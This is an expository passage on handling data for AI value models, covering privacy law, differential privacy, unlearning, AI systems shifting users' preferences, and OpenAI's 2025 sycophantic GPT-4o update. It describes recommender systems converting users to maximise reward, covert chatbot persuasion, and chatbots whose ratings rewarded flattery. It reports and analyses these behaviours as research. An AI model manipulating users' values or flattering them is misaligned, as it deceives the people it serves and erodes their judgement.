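A company must have a specific purpose for collecting data and may not later use them for an incompatible one. If its email assistant reads messages to draft replies, the company must therefore justify using those messages to train a value model too. It also needs a legal basis, usually consent or a "legitimate interest" that people's interests don't outweigh. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists legitimate interests among its grounds for using data. People can object to any use of their data that relies on legitimate interests. Companies must also collect no more data than the purpose requires and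 keep them no longer than necessary, so an archive kept in case it proves useful is hard to defend.

The GDPR bans the use of data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, health, sexual orientation and a few other matters, unless an exception applies. For a value model, the most relevant exception is explicit consent. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. In that case, readers could infer a person's sexual orientation from the published name of their partner. By the same reasoning, a month of daytime fasting recorded in a meal planner probably counts as data on religion, and how much importance a panel member places on purity might too.

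Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal stops future use but doesn't make earlier use unlawful. The person can then have their data deleted unless the company has another legal ground for keeping it, and the company normally has a month to respond. Data used for research or statistics is exempt if deletion would seriously impair that work.

The law was less clear about trained models until the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion in December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it is insignificant, which regulators must judge case by case. If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the data or even the model. King and colleagues note that in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has made three companies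 delete their data and algorithms, though none was a large language model developer. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would make it easier to rely on legitimate interests for AI training.

### Keeping data on the device

A company can't leak or misuse records that it never receives. The meal planner could store a user's history on her phone and adapt to her there. Freedman's design suits this because a phone can easily fit and store its owner's weights.

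The shared reward functions still need data from many people. In federated training, the company sends the current model to many phones. Each phone trains its copy on its owner's comparisons and sends back only the parameter changes. The company averages these changes, updates the model and sends it out again.

These changes can give away the choices behind them. Take the reward model with weights for warmth and brevity. After a single comparison, training moves the weights by some positive multiple of

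scores of the chosen answer − scores of the rejected answer

If the woman picks the chatty draft, her phone sends the company an update that raises the weight on warmth and lowers the weight on brevity. The update does the opposite if she picks the brisk draft, so the company can infer her choice. This is harder with larger models, but researchers have reconstructed training examples from their updates too.

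Secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Two phones share a random number, say 417. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it from its own. Neither message reveals an update by itself, but the random numbers cancel when the company adds the messages together, leaving the total it needs.

Totals can still reveal one person's preference. Suppose 301 of 500 panel members prefer the chatty draft in March. One woman then leaves, nobody else changes their mind, and in April the total is 300 of 499. Anyone who sees both totals and knows that she left can infer that she preferred the chatty draft.

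### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, prevents this by adding random noise to results. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

The number ε limits how much the result can reveal about her, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose an observer knows everyone else's answers and thinks she is equally likely to prefer either draft. After seeing a result with ε = 0.5, he can be at most 62% sure which draft she prefers, while with ε = 6 he could be up to 99.8% sure.

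For a count, the company can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε, or 2.8 people when ε is 0.5. In a panel of 500, that adds an error of about 0.6 percentage points, much less than the sampling error of 2.2 points.

The error from noise grows with the number of questions. If the company publishes results for all ten core questions and wants a total ε of 0.5, each question gets 0.05, and the error rises to 5.7 points. A panel of 5,000 would bring it back down to 0.6, because the same amount of noise matters less in a larger group. Differential privacy therefore adds much less error for a product with many users than for a small panel.

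### How privacy losses add up

Continued collection makes privacy harder to protect, because every new result reveals a little more about the same people. Under basic composition, the ε values add up, so 12 monthly releases about the same person at ε = 0.5 give a total of 6. If an observer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that this person holds some belief, one release can raise that to at most 1.6%, but all 12 could raise it to 80%.

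A system can look more private than it is if its developer reports only the privacy loss from each item of data. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) found that Apple kept the loss per item to 1 or 2 but allowed a total loss of up to 16 per day, with a new allowance every day.

Basic composition assumes the worst case, in which every noisy result points in the same direction. This is very unlikely over many releases. If the company accepts a small probability δ that the guarantee fails (this δ has nothing to do with the drift in Freedman's bound), a standard formula for k releases gives

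total ε = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

With δ at one in 100,000, the formula gives a total ε of about 5.5 for a year of daily releases at ε = 0.05, compared with 18.25 under basic composition. For the 12 monthly releases at ε = 0.5, it gives 12.2, so the basic composition total of 6 still applies. Tighter accounting is useful for the thousands of small steps in training a model, but it doesn't lower the total for a company that publishes a dozen fairly revealing results.

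Recruiting new participants helps much more. If every monthly survey uses different people, nobody's privacy loss exceeds 0.5, however many years the surveys continue. If a panel replaces a fifth of its members every round and nobody serves more than five rounds, the limit is 2.5. Google does something similar for its phone keyboard by restricting how often each phone takes part in training. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than 20 models trained this way.

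These limits assume that the company uses each person's answers only once. If a woman's comparisons stay in a six-quarter window, they go into six updates. At a loss of 0.5 per update, her total loss is 3, even though she answered questions on only one day. Under pooling, her loss grows with every update.

For simple statistics, the company can avoid this by adding noise once and storing only the noisy totals. It can then discount and combine old totals as often as it likes, because further calculations on them reveal nothing more about anyone. Replaying individual comparisons to prevent forgetting doesn't have this advantage.

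A company could also collect less data when nothing has changed. In *Local Differential Privacy for Evolving Data* (2018), Joseph, Roth and colleagues have users' devices cast noisy votes on whether the last published estimate is out of date. The company gathers data for a new estimate only when enough devices vote yes. The privacy loss then depends on how often the population changes instead of how often the company checks. For values that stay the same for years, this could greatly reduce the privacy loss.

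### Private training on preferences

Developers usually train a whole model privately by limiting how far each example can move the parameters and adding noise at every step. This can make the model perform much worse. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that it had trained this way from the start. The training used an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). VaultGemma performed about as well as non-private models from five years earlier.

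A simpler method works for comparisons when only the choice is sensitive and the two drafts are not. The woman's phone can report her true choice with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite choice otherwise. With ε = 1, it reports her true choice 73% of the time. If people like her choose the chatty draft 73% of the time, the company will record it as the winner in only 61% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to those records would score the drafts 0.43 apart instead of 1. The company can correct for this because it knows how often phones flip the answer, but it needs roughly five times as many comparisons for the same precision.

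*PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reduces the loss of accuracy by training in stages. A model trained on the first batch of noisy choices helps to label the next batch, which corrects some of the flipped choices. At the same level of privacy, answers from the model trained in stages won up to 2.5 times as often as those from a model trained on flipped choices alone, and up to three times as often as those from a model trained with noise at every step. These are the best cases, and they compare only private methods, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer loses by adding privacy.

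Flipping choices doesn't hide the text of a request. To protect the text, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, used a privacy-preserving method to train a generator on real requests. They then used it to produce artificial requests for training and for human workers to judge. The resulting models did about as well as models trained on real requests. A company can reuse the artificial requests without further privacy loss, but this year's set won't include the new situations that people face next year.

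A developer should also check what a published ε covers. If it covers a single comparison, the total privacy loss for someone who makes 40 comparisons at ε = 1 could reach ε = 40, a level that offers no meaningful protection.

### Removing someone from a trained model

A company can delete a person's records within weeks, but this doesn't undo their effect on models already trained on them. Training makes a very large number of small adjustments to the same parameters, and no parameter corresponds to a single person. Anthropic tells users that it won't use deleted conversations to train future models, but that they remain in training runs already under way and in finished models.

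How much this matters depends on the model. Her 40 comparisons are a tiny part of the 20,000 that the email company collects in a quarter, so the shared reward model would score almost every draft the same without them. Her personal reward model is trained entirely on her choices, but the company can delete it. The worst case is a large language model that has memorised something distinctive, such as a sentence from one of her emails.

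The only sure remedy is to retrain without her data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) reduces the computation this takes by dividing the data into parts, training a model on each and combining their predictions. If the email company split its 500 panel members into 20 groups, it would have to retrain only one model when someone left. But each model would learn from just 25 people, and the combined predictions would probably be less accurate.

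Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. This is faster but unreliable. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Storing the parameters less precisely, a routine way to save memory, raised the figure to 83%, which showed that the methods had hidden much of the knowledge without removing it.

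Scheduled retraining works better for the email company. If the company retrains from the original model every quarter, it only has to leave out the data of people who have withdrawn. If a woman withdraws just after a training run begins, the new model will still include her data. That model enters service four weeks later and is used for 13 weeks, so her data stops having an influence after about 17 weeks. Monthly retraining would shorten this to about eight weeks and cost roughly $37,000 more a year.

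This works only if nothing from the old model carries over. A policy that continues from last quarter's version keeps the effects of her data indefinitely. The same is true of Freedman's shared functions, which may stay in use for years. Withdrawals can also distort the remaining data. If many members of a religious minority withdraw after a leak, the next model will represent their values less well.

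### Tracking change without tracking people

A privacy guarantee strong enough to hide a woman's answers from the company also hides changes in her preferences. Suppose her phone randomly flips some of her choices before sending them, with ε = 0.5. The company would see her choose the chatty draft 44% of the time before her preference reverses and 56% afterwards. Twenty choices are too few to distinguish these rates reliably, yet they would already bring her total privacy loss to ε = 10. The company therefore can't track her preferences closely and also keep her answers private, but it can leave the tracking to her phone.

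The company can track a population without linking records by questioning new people each round. This takes more people for the same precision, 500 a round instead of 150 in the earlier example, but at $7.14 each the additional 350 cost only about $2,500. The bigger drawback is that separate samples don't show whether people have changed their minds or newcomers have replaced them.

Phones can supply some of that information without a central record. In the navigation company's test, each phone could store its owner's answers from March, compare them with those from September and report only how many of the ten had changed. Secure aggregation would combine these numbers, so the company would learn that 26% of answers had changed but not whose. One driver can alter the total by up to ten, so with ε = 0.5 the noise would add an error of 2.8 percentage points for 100 drivers and 0.3 for 1,000.

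The company couldn't contact the drivers whose preferences had reversed, because it wouldn't know who they were. But each driver's phone could prompt her for her reasons and let her decide whether to send them. Gebreegziabher and colleagues similarly kept each user's browsing history in the browser unless the user agreed to share a stated period of it. If the company still needs linked records, it can recruit a small panel of people who explicitly agree to them for a fixed term, and destroy the list connecting names to answers when the term ends.

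## When the AI changes the values it learns from

A change in someone's choices may be caused by the AI system that learns from those choices. An assistant affects the people who use it, and their later choices become training data. The next model then learns preferences that its predecessor influenced as if people had formed them on their own.

Suppose 60% of the email company's users prefer brisk drafts, which gives a reward difference of 0.41. With β = 0.1, the assistant turns this into odds of about 58 to one and writes brisk drafts 98% of the time. Suppose also that each quarter, 5% of the users who still prefer chatty drafts come to prefer brisk ones because they rarely see anything else. After two years, 73% of users prefer brisk drafts, whereas without the assistant the share would still be 60%. When the company refits its reward model, the difference rises to 1.02 and the odds to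 about 26,000 to one.

The company's tests for noise would correctly confirm that these users' values have changed. Each version of the assistant wrote the drafts that most people liked at the time, and nobody designed it to persuade anyone. Here, a shared reward model pulls the minority towards the majority, whereas the assistant in the lag equations of Tomašev and colleagues pulls each user back towards her own past values.

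### A reward function that the AI can change

Carroll and colleagues, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a formal treatment. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single reward function throughout. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers everything that affects how she judges the AI's actions, including her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ:

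(situation, θ, AI's action) → (next situation, next θ)

reward = R_θ(situation, AI's action, next situation)

The same person can now score the same action differently at different times, so an instruction to maximise her reward is incomplete until somebody decides which θ to use.

In their main example, a recommender system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing turns him back. His scores depend on which state he is in:

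| AI's action | Bob as he was | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob's preferences haven't changed yet when he sees it. Every later one scores +100. Over H steps, influencing him scores −100 + 100 × (H − 1), and leaving him alone scores 10 × H. The system therefore leaves him alone over two steps (0 against 20) but turns him into a conspiracy theorist over three (100 against 30). Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have a similar objective, since they maximise total clicks, and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

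A stronger objection from the original Bob would only delay the problem. If he hated conspiracy theories ten times as much and scored the first one at −1,000, influence would still score higher overall from the 13th step, because he objects once and the new Bob approves at every step afterwards. Carroll and colleagues consider letting the original Bob's objection grow with the length of the plan, but the new Bob could then raise his scores in reply, and the two would keep raising them without end. They also doubt that the two Bobs' scores can be compared at all.

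They prove a more general result for simple worlds with two reward functions, where the second cannot change back to the first. If the best long-run average reward is higher after influence than without it, a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will influence the person whenever it plans far enough ahead.

### Lock-in and the limits of retraining

An obvious fix is to score everything by the values Bob held at the start. The system then leaves him alone, because the original Bob gives conspiracy theories −100 at every step. This works only if the developer recorded his values before he became a conspiracy theorist. Otherwise, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he somehow returns to his old self, it will convert him again over his objections. This is lock-in, because the system keeps his values from changing when they otherwise would. Carroll and colleagues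 describe a more ordinary case, a therapy chatbot that learns its reward function from a man who endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those habits after he would otherwise have begun to question them.

Retraining addresses many of the other ways a value model goes out of date, but it may not help here. If the developer asks Bob again next quarter, he will sincerely give conspiracy theories +100, and the new reward model will match the old one. New data would reveal the problem only if something else changed Bob's mind and the developer happened to ask before the system changed it back. For the email company, retraining made the problem worse, because each new reward model favoured brisk drafts more strongly than the last.

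Scoring by someone's initial values can even lead a system to change those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that scores by this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores every further step at −10, but the system keeps him writing because it still uses the values he had before he tried it.

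### Eight choices of judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI system could pursue when its actions can change the person it serves. The objectives differ mainly in whose judgement counts. The table shows how a system pursuing each objective would treat Bob before he becomes a conspiracy theorist and Derek before he becomes a poet.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
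|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
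| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves his development unchanged | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that the developer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The first four objectives use the person's judgement at some point during his time with the system. Real-time reward encourages the system to make people easier to please, and initial reward can lock people into their initial values. Final reward gives the system even more freedom to change values than real-time reward does, because the original Bob's objection never counts. Converting him is worthwhile after a single step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on comparisons most resembles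 final reward, since people judge an answer after reading it and the answer may have swayed them. Myopic reward ignores everything beyond the next step, so the system can't plan to benefit from a later change in someone's values, but it can't foresee later harm either.

Two other objectives depend on how the person would have developed without the AI. Natural shifts reward uses the judgements he would have had at each point. It fails Derek because he would have kept his ambition to be a poet if nobody had encouraged him, so the objective would still use the judgements of someone with that ambition. Constrained real-time reward avoids this problem by forbidding the system to alter his development at all. That would rule out a good tutor or therapist, whose purpose is to change people. Both objectives also require a developer to know what would have happened without the system, which is hard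 to determine for an assistant that someone uses every day.

Privileged reward works well if the developer picks the right version of the person, but choosing that version is the original problem. Pareto unambiguous desirability avoids the choice by letting the system act only if every version of the person would be at least as satisfied as if it had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. The original Bob would object to any conspiracy theory, so the system does nothing. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many settings, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

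They then change the story but keep Bob's numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and doing nothing at +10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at +100 and doing nothing at −100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but not want the recommender to convert Bob. An objective that depends only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

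This argument is more damaging than the flaws of any one objective, because it also applies to objectives that nobody has proposed yet. A developer could reply that the descriptions are incomplete, and that a fuller model could include the facts that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that developers could supply every such fact for a system that gives advice on everything. Somebody still has to judge which changes are legitimate, and the philosophical tests discussed earlier give conflicting answers.

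### Why the planning horizon doesn't settle it

Bob's case suggests that a system should not plan far ahead. With a short horizon, it can't carry out influence that takes many steps, and influence that starts with a loss has no time to make up for it.

Clickbait shows the opposite pattern, because a misleading headline earns a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead chooses the misleading headline, while one that looks further ahead avoids it because it predicts the lost clicks. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also lets a system find slower strategies, such as building a habit that users find hard to break. Lengthening the horizon may therefore replace clickbait with addiction, and shortening it may do the reverse. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence is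 the best policy whenever the horizon is an odd number of steps, but never when it is even.

A short planning horizon also doesn't prevent an AI from influencing people without planning to. The email assistant planned no further than the draft it was writing, yet in two years it raised the share of its users who favoured brisk emails by 13 percentage points.

### How much AI shifts people's views

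Bob and Derek are invented, but researchers have measured how far AI systems change real people's opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that ended in October 2026. Registered voters in three US states used a specially built chatbot for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For one group, the chatbot spent the next eight weeks arguing against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

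Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. For a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, this is equivalent to changing support by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. With its margin of error, the smaller figure ranges from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so covert persuasion may have had no effect on it.

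One reason is that basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it. But low exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings to discuss basic income had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, and they were no more persuaded.

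Some of the gap may be due to persuasion fading over time. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Covert persuasion had an effect of 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for it in the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. The comparison is only suggestive, because people's use of the chatbot determined which group they were in. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to praise it. Their views shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

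AI can strongly influence people's views by arguing openly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for policies in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. Elite debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, raised it by about 8. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. An AI limited to human length and speed did no better than coached debaters, so much of the advantage seems to come from the quantity of information.

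Evidence on moral values is thinner. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a chatbot that argued about moral questions with a neutral one, in about 50 people. An index of how far people moved in the intended direction was 0.087 for the arguing chatbot and −0.020 for the neutral one straight after the conversation. Two weeks later it was 0.158 and 0.030. It would be surprising if a short chat affected people more after two weeks than on the day, and the later difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043) with two outliers removed. The study is a reason to run a larger one but can't establish how long such changes last.

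AI has had longer-lasting effects on factual beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. An AI can evidently have the opposite effect on real people from the one the recommender had on Bob.

In nearly all of these studies, the AI had instructions to persuade people. The email assistant has no such instructions and influences people through the drafts it repeatedly offers them. The closest evidence is a 2023 experiment, also cited by Tomašev and colleagues, in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's own views on policy. An assistant's tone is also present in every draft, while it rarely has an opportunity to make arguments about basic income. None of these studies measured how two years of brisk drafts affect someone's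 taste in emails, and the example's figure of 5% per quarter is a guess.

Velez and colleagues also tested what training on approval might encourage. They found that an open-source reward model scored covertly persuasive replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages. Training on approval would therefore tend to discourage open lobbying but might leave a subtle slant in place. Users did notice the covert persuasion slightly. They rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, but used it about as much as everyone else did.

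### From persuasion to a society's values

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and their users will reinforce one another until a whole society settles on the same views, and tests this claim in three ways. It defines "lock-in" as a state in which one set of ideas becomes dominant and hard to dislodge, whether or not people's views would otherwise have changed.

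In the mathematical model, one AI and a group of people all try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone takes new measurements at every step, so each person would eventually find the right answer alone. People also learn from the AI's estimate, and the AI learns from theirs. The AI discounts the people's stated confidence by a factor λ₁, and they discount the AI's by a factor λ₂. But nobody accounts for the feedback loop this creates. The AI's estimate already contains a person's earlier opinion, so when she learns from it, she counts her own opinion again as independent evidence.

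Every time confidence travels from the AI to the people and back, it comes out multiplied by

number of people × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 people and both factors at 0.09, the product is 0.81, so recycled opinions fade and everyone reaches the right answer. With both factors at 0.11, the product is 1.21. Confidence from recycled opinions then grows exponentially, while confidence from new measurements grows only at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh later evidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the truth when the product is above 1.

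A trust factor as low as 0.11 is enough for lock-in only because the AI adds up the confidence of 100 people. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. If the AI gave each person a weight of 0.01, the result would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The model also concerns a question with a right answer. There is no right answer to how warm an email should be, so repeated measurements can't pull people back to one.

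For their second test, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a small language model play people with opinions on four controversial topics from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's own views, then revised their opinions. On all four topics, the group ended close to one extreme. But the researchers told the simulated people that the authority was an expert and specified how much to trust it. Real people may trust a chatbot less, and they hear from many other sources.

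The third test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, kept the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. Over the year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. For the most active 1% of users, six measures of variety all pointed to a fall after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

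Gradual changes in who uses a website don't easily explain a sudden turn on the date of an update. But a new version may also be good at different things, which would change what people ask it. People who ask about fewer moral topics haven't necessarily changed their minds about any of them. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occur and call their results early-stage evidence.

The claim about society holds only if AI systems shift many people in the same direction, the shifts last, and the next models learn them and push further the same way. The persuasion experiments support the first step when somebody instructs an AI to argue for one side, and give mixed evidence on whether shifts last. No study has followed a shift in people's values through the training of a new model and back to its users. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the effects of covert persuasion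 showed no sign of building up from week to week. Still, a small effect can matter if it persists. A lasting shift of one percentage point every eight weeks would be about 13 times as fast as the half-point a year that generational replacement produced in the earlier example.

### Comparison groups and earlier records

A developer who wants to know how much of a change its system caused needs to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. Kanwal and Tran describe a precedent from social media, an experiment before the 2018 US elections in which some people gave up Facebook. Those who gave it up followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being than those who kept using it.

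Suppose the email company follows 500 users and 500 people without the assistant, and both groups answer the same questions at the start and after two years. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.7, the margin of error for the difference between the groups' changes is about 4.8 points, so the company could easily detect the assistant's 13-point effect. With quarterly rounds, the second group would cost $15,900 a year, as much as the company's existing panel. A one-point effect would be far harder to measure, because reducing the margin of error to one point would take about 11,500 people in each group and cost around $180,000 per round, more than the company's yearly budget.

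People who avoid AI differ from those who use it, so the company should assign the groups at random. But it can't easily keep a random group away from AI for two years, and even people who never open the assistant will receive emails that it wrote for others. If those emails change their taste too, the comparison will understate the effect. A more practical design is to give a random group of users an assistant that writes brisk and chatty drafts equally often. This measures only the effect of the usual assistant writing one style more often than the other, and some users will get drafts they like less.

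Records from before people used the system make small effects much easier to detect. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of covert persuasion with a standard error of 0.018. Simply comparing the groups' final answers would have given a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the effect itself. The estimate was presumably more precise because it took account of what each person thought beforehand. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used a similar design with 124 people, testing them on moral dilemmas a week before some of them discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot and again two weeks afterwards.

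Developers can't use earlier records to separate the AI's influence from everything else that has happened since. These records also become scarcer every year, and there may never be any for today's children. Privacy law limits how long a company may keep them. If a developer trained on the old records instead of using them only for comparison, it would be scoring people by their initial values, which would start to lock those values in.

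Even with a perfect measurement, the company would still have to decide what to do. Users who have come to like brisk emails really do like them, and chatty drafts would now annoy them. The company could accept those users' new preference and offer everyone both kinds of draft from time to time, so that the assistant doesn't shift anyone's preferences further. The developer of a system like the one that shortlists tenants in South House would have a stronger reason to return to the comparison group's answers, because influence on its users could leave other people without a home.

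### Limits on what the system may optimise

Another remedy is to avoid training a system to maximise people's approval over long periods. This would remove the reward for converting Bob. But the system then couldn't learn from late ratings, which are the most useful ones for something like career advice. A developer could still collect them and use them only as a check. The remedy also wouldn't prevent clickbait, or flattery that gets a good rating immediately.

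Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that showing people a general warning before an AI tried to change their minds offered some protection. A warning can put people on guard against an argument, but it is less likely to help with an assistant's habitual tone, which contains no argument for them to dispute.

Kanwal and Tran propose a broader approach in *Constructive Alignment*. They consider influence unavoidable and often good, so they want developers to govern how people's preferences develop. A system would still try to improve people's lives, but only within five constraints:

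- It keeps conflict between someone's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values below a set limit.
- At the end of the period, the person would not prefer some readily available alternative to what happened.
- It doesn't move her preferences too far from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- It doesn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

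Together, these constraints handle Bob better than most of the eight objectives do. As a conspiracy theorist, he would endorse what had happened to him, so the second constraint wouldn't protect him, but the limits on influence and on false beliefs would. They could also let the trainer nudge Diana, if the baseline were a human trainer instead of no trainer. Kanwal and Tran suggest such a baseline for education, where it might be a human tutor.

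The limit on influence is the main protection in matters of taste, where no facts are at stake, but its formula has gaps. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under the baseline. If a system were equally likely to push her ten points one way or ten points the other, her expected preferences would not change, and the measured influence would be zero. Kanwal and Tran intend one part of the formula to limit the speed of change, but that part caps the total distance from the baseline at each moment. In the email example, the distance is 2 points after one quarter, 3.9 after two and 5.7 after three. A cap of 5 points would stop the assistant in the third quarter, even though the change was slowing down. It would also allow a jump of 4 points in a single week.

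Before developers could use the proposal, they would have to decide how to measure preferences and beliefs, where to set the limits and which baseline to choose, all of which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works poorly when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Measuring the beliefs behind people's preferences would also mean collecting some of the most sensitive data a company could hold. This would be disproportionate for a navigation system, and Kanwal and Tran suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A chatbot that someone confides in every evening would then need far closer checks than a tool that picks her route to work.

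## Checking an update before release

Feedback can make a value model worse, because some of it is dishonest and because people sometimes honestly reward answers that are bad for them. Developers therefore have to test each update before releasing it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a bad update to ChatGPT despite testing it, and published two accounts of what went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of each user, and a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together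 weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, the honest answer leads by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. If the main signal's weight falls to 70%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the best policy switches from favouring the honest answer by about 400 to one to favouring the flattering answer by about 7 to one.

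The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none identified sycophancy as the problem. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. The company gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

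The A/B test was poor evidence because its measures included thumbs-up ratings. A model trained to get those ratings will do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

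OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some versions early. OpenAI's later *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares an updated model from October with the August version on new sets of tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

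Other developers have found that thumbs ratings reward the wrong behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them and wishing them good night. A reward model fitted to those ratings learned to favour flattery. Users also seldom rated clarifying questions, so the reward model favoured long answers over asking what someone meant. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on the ratings and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

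### Models that single out susceptible users

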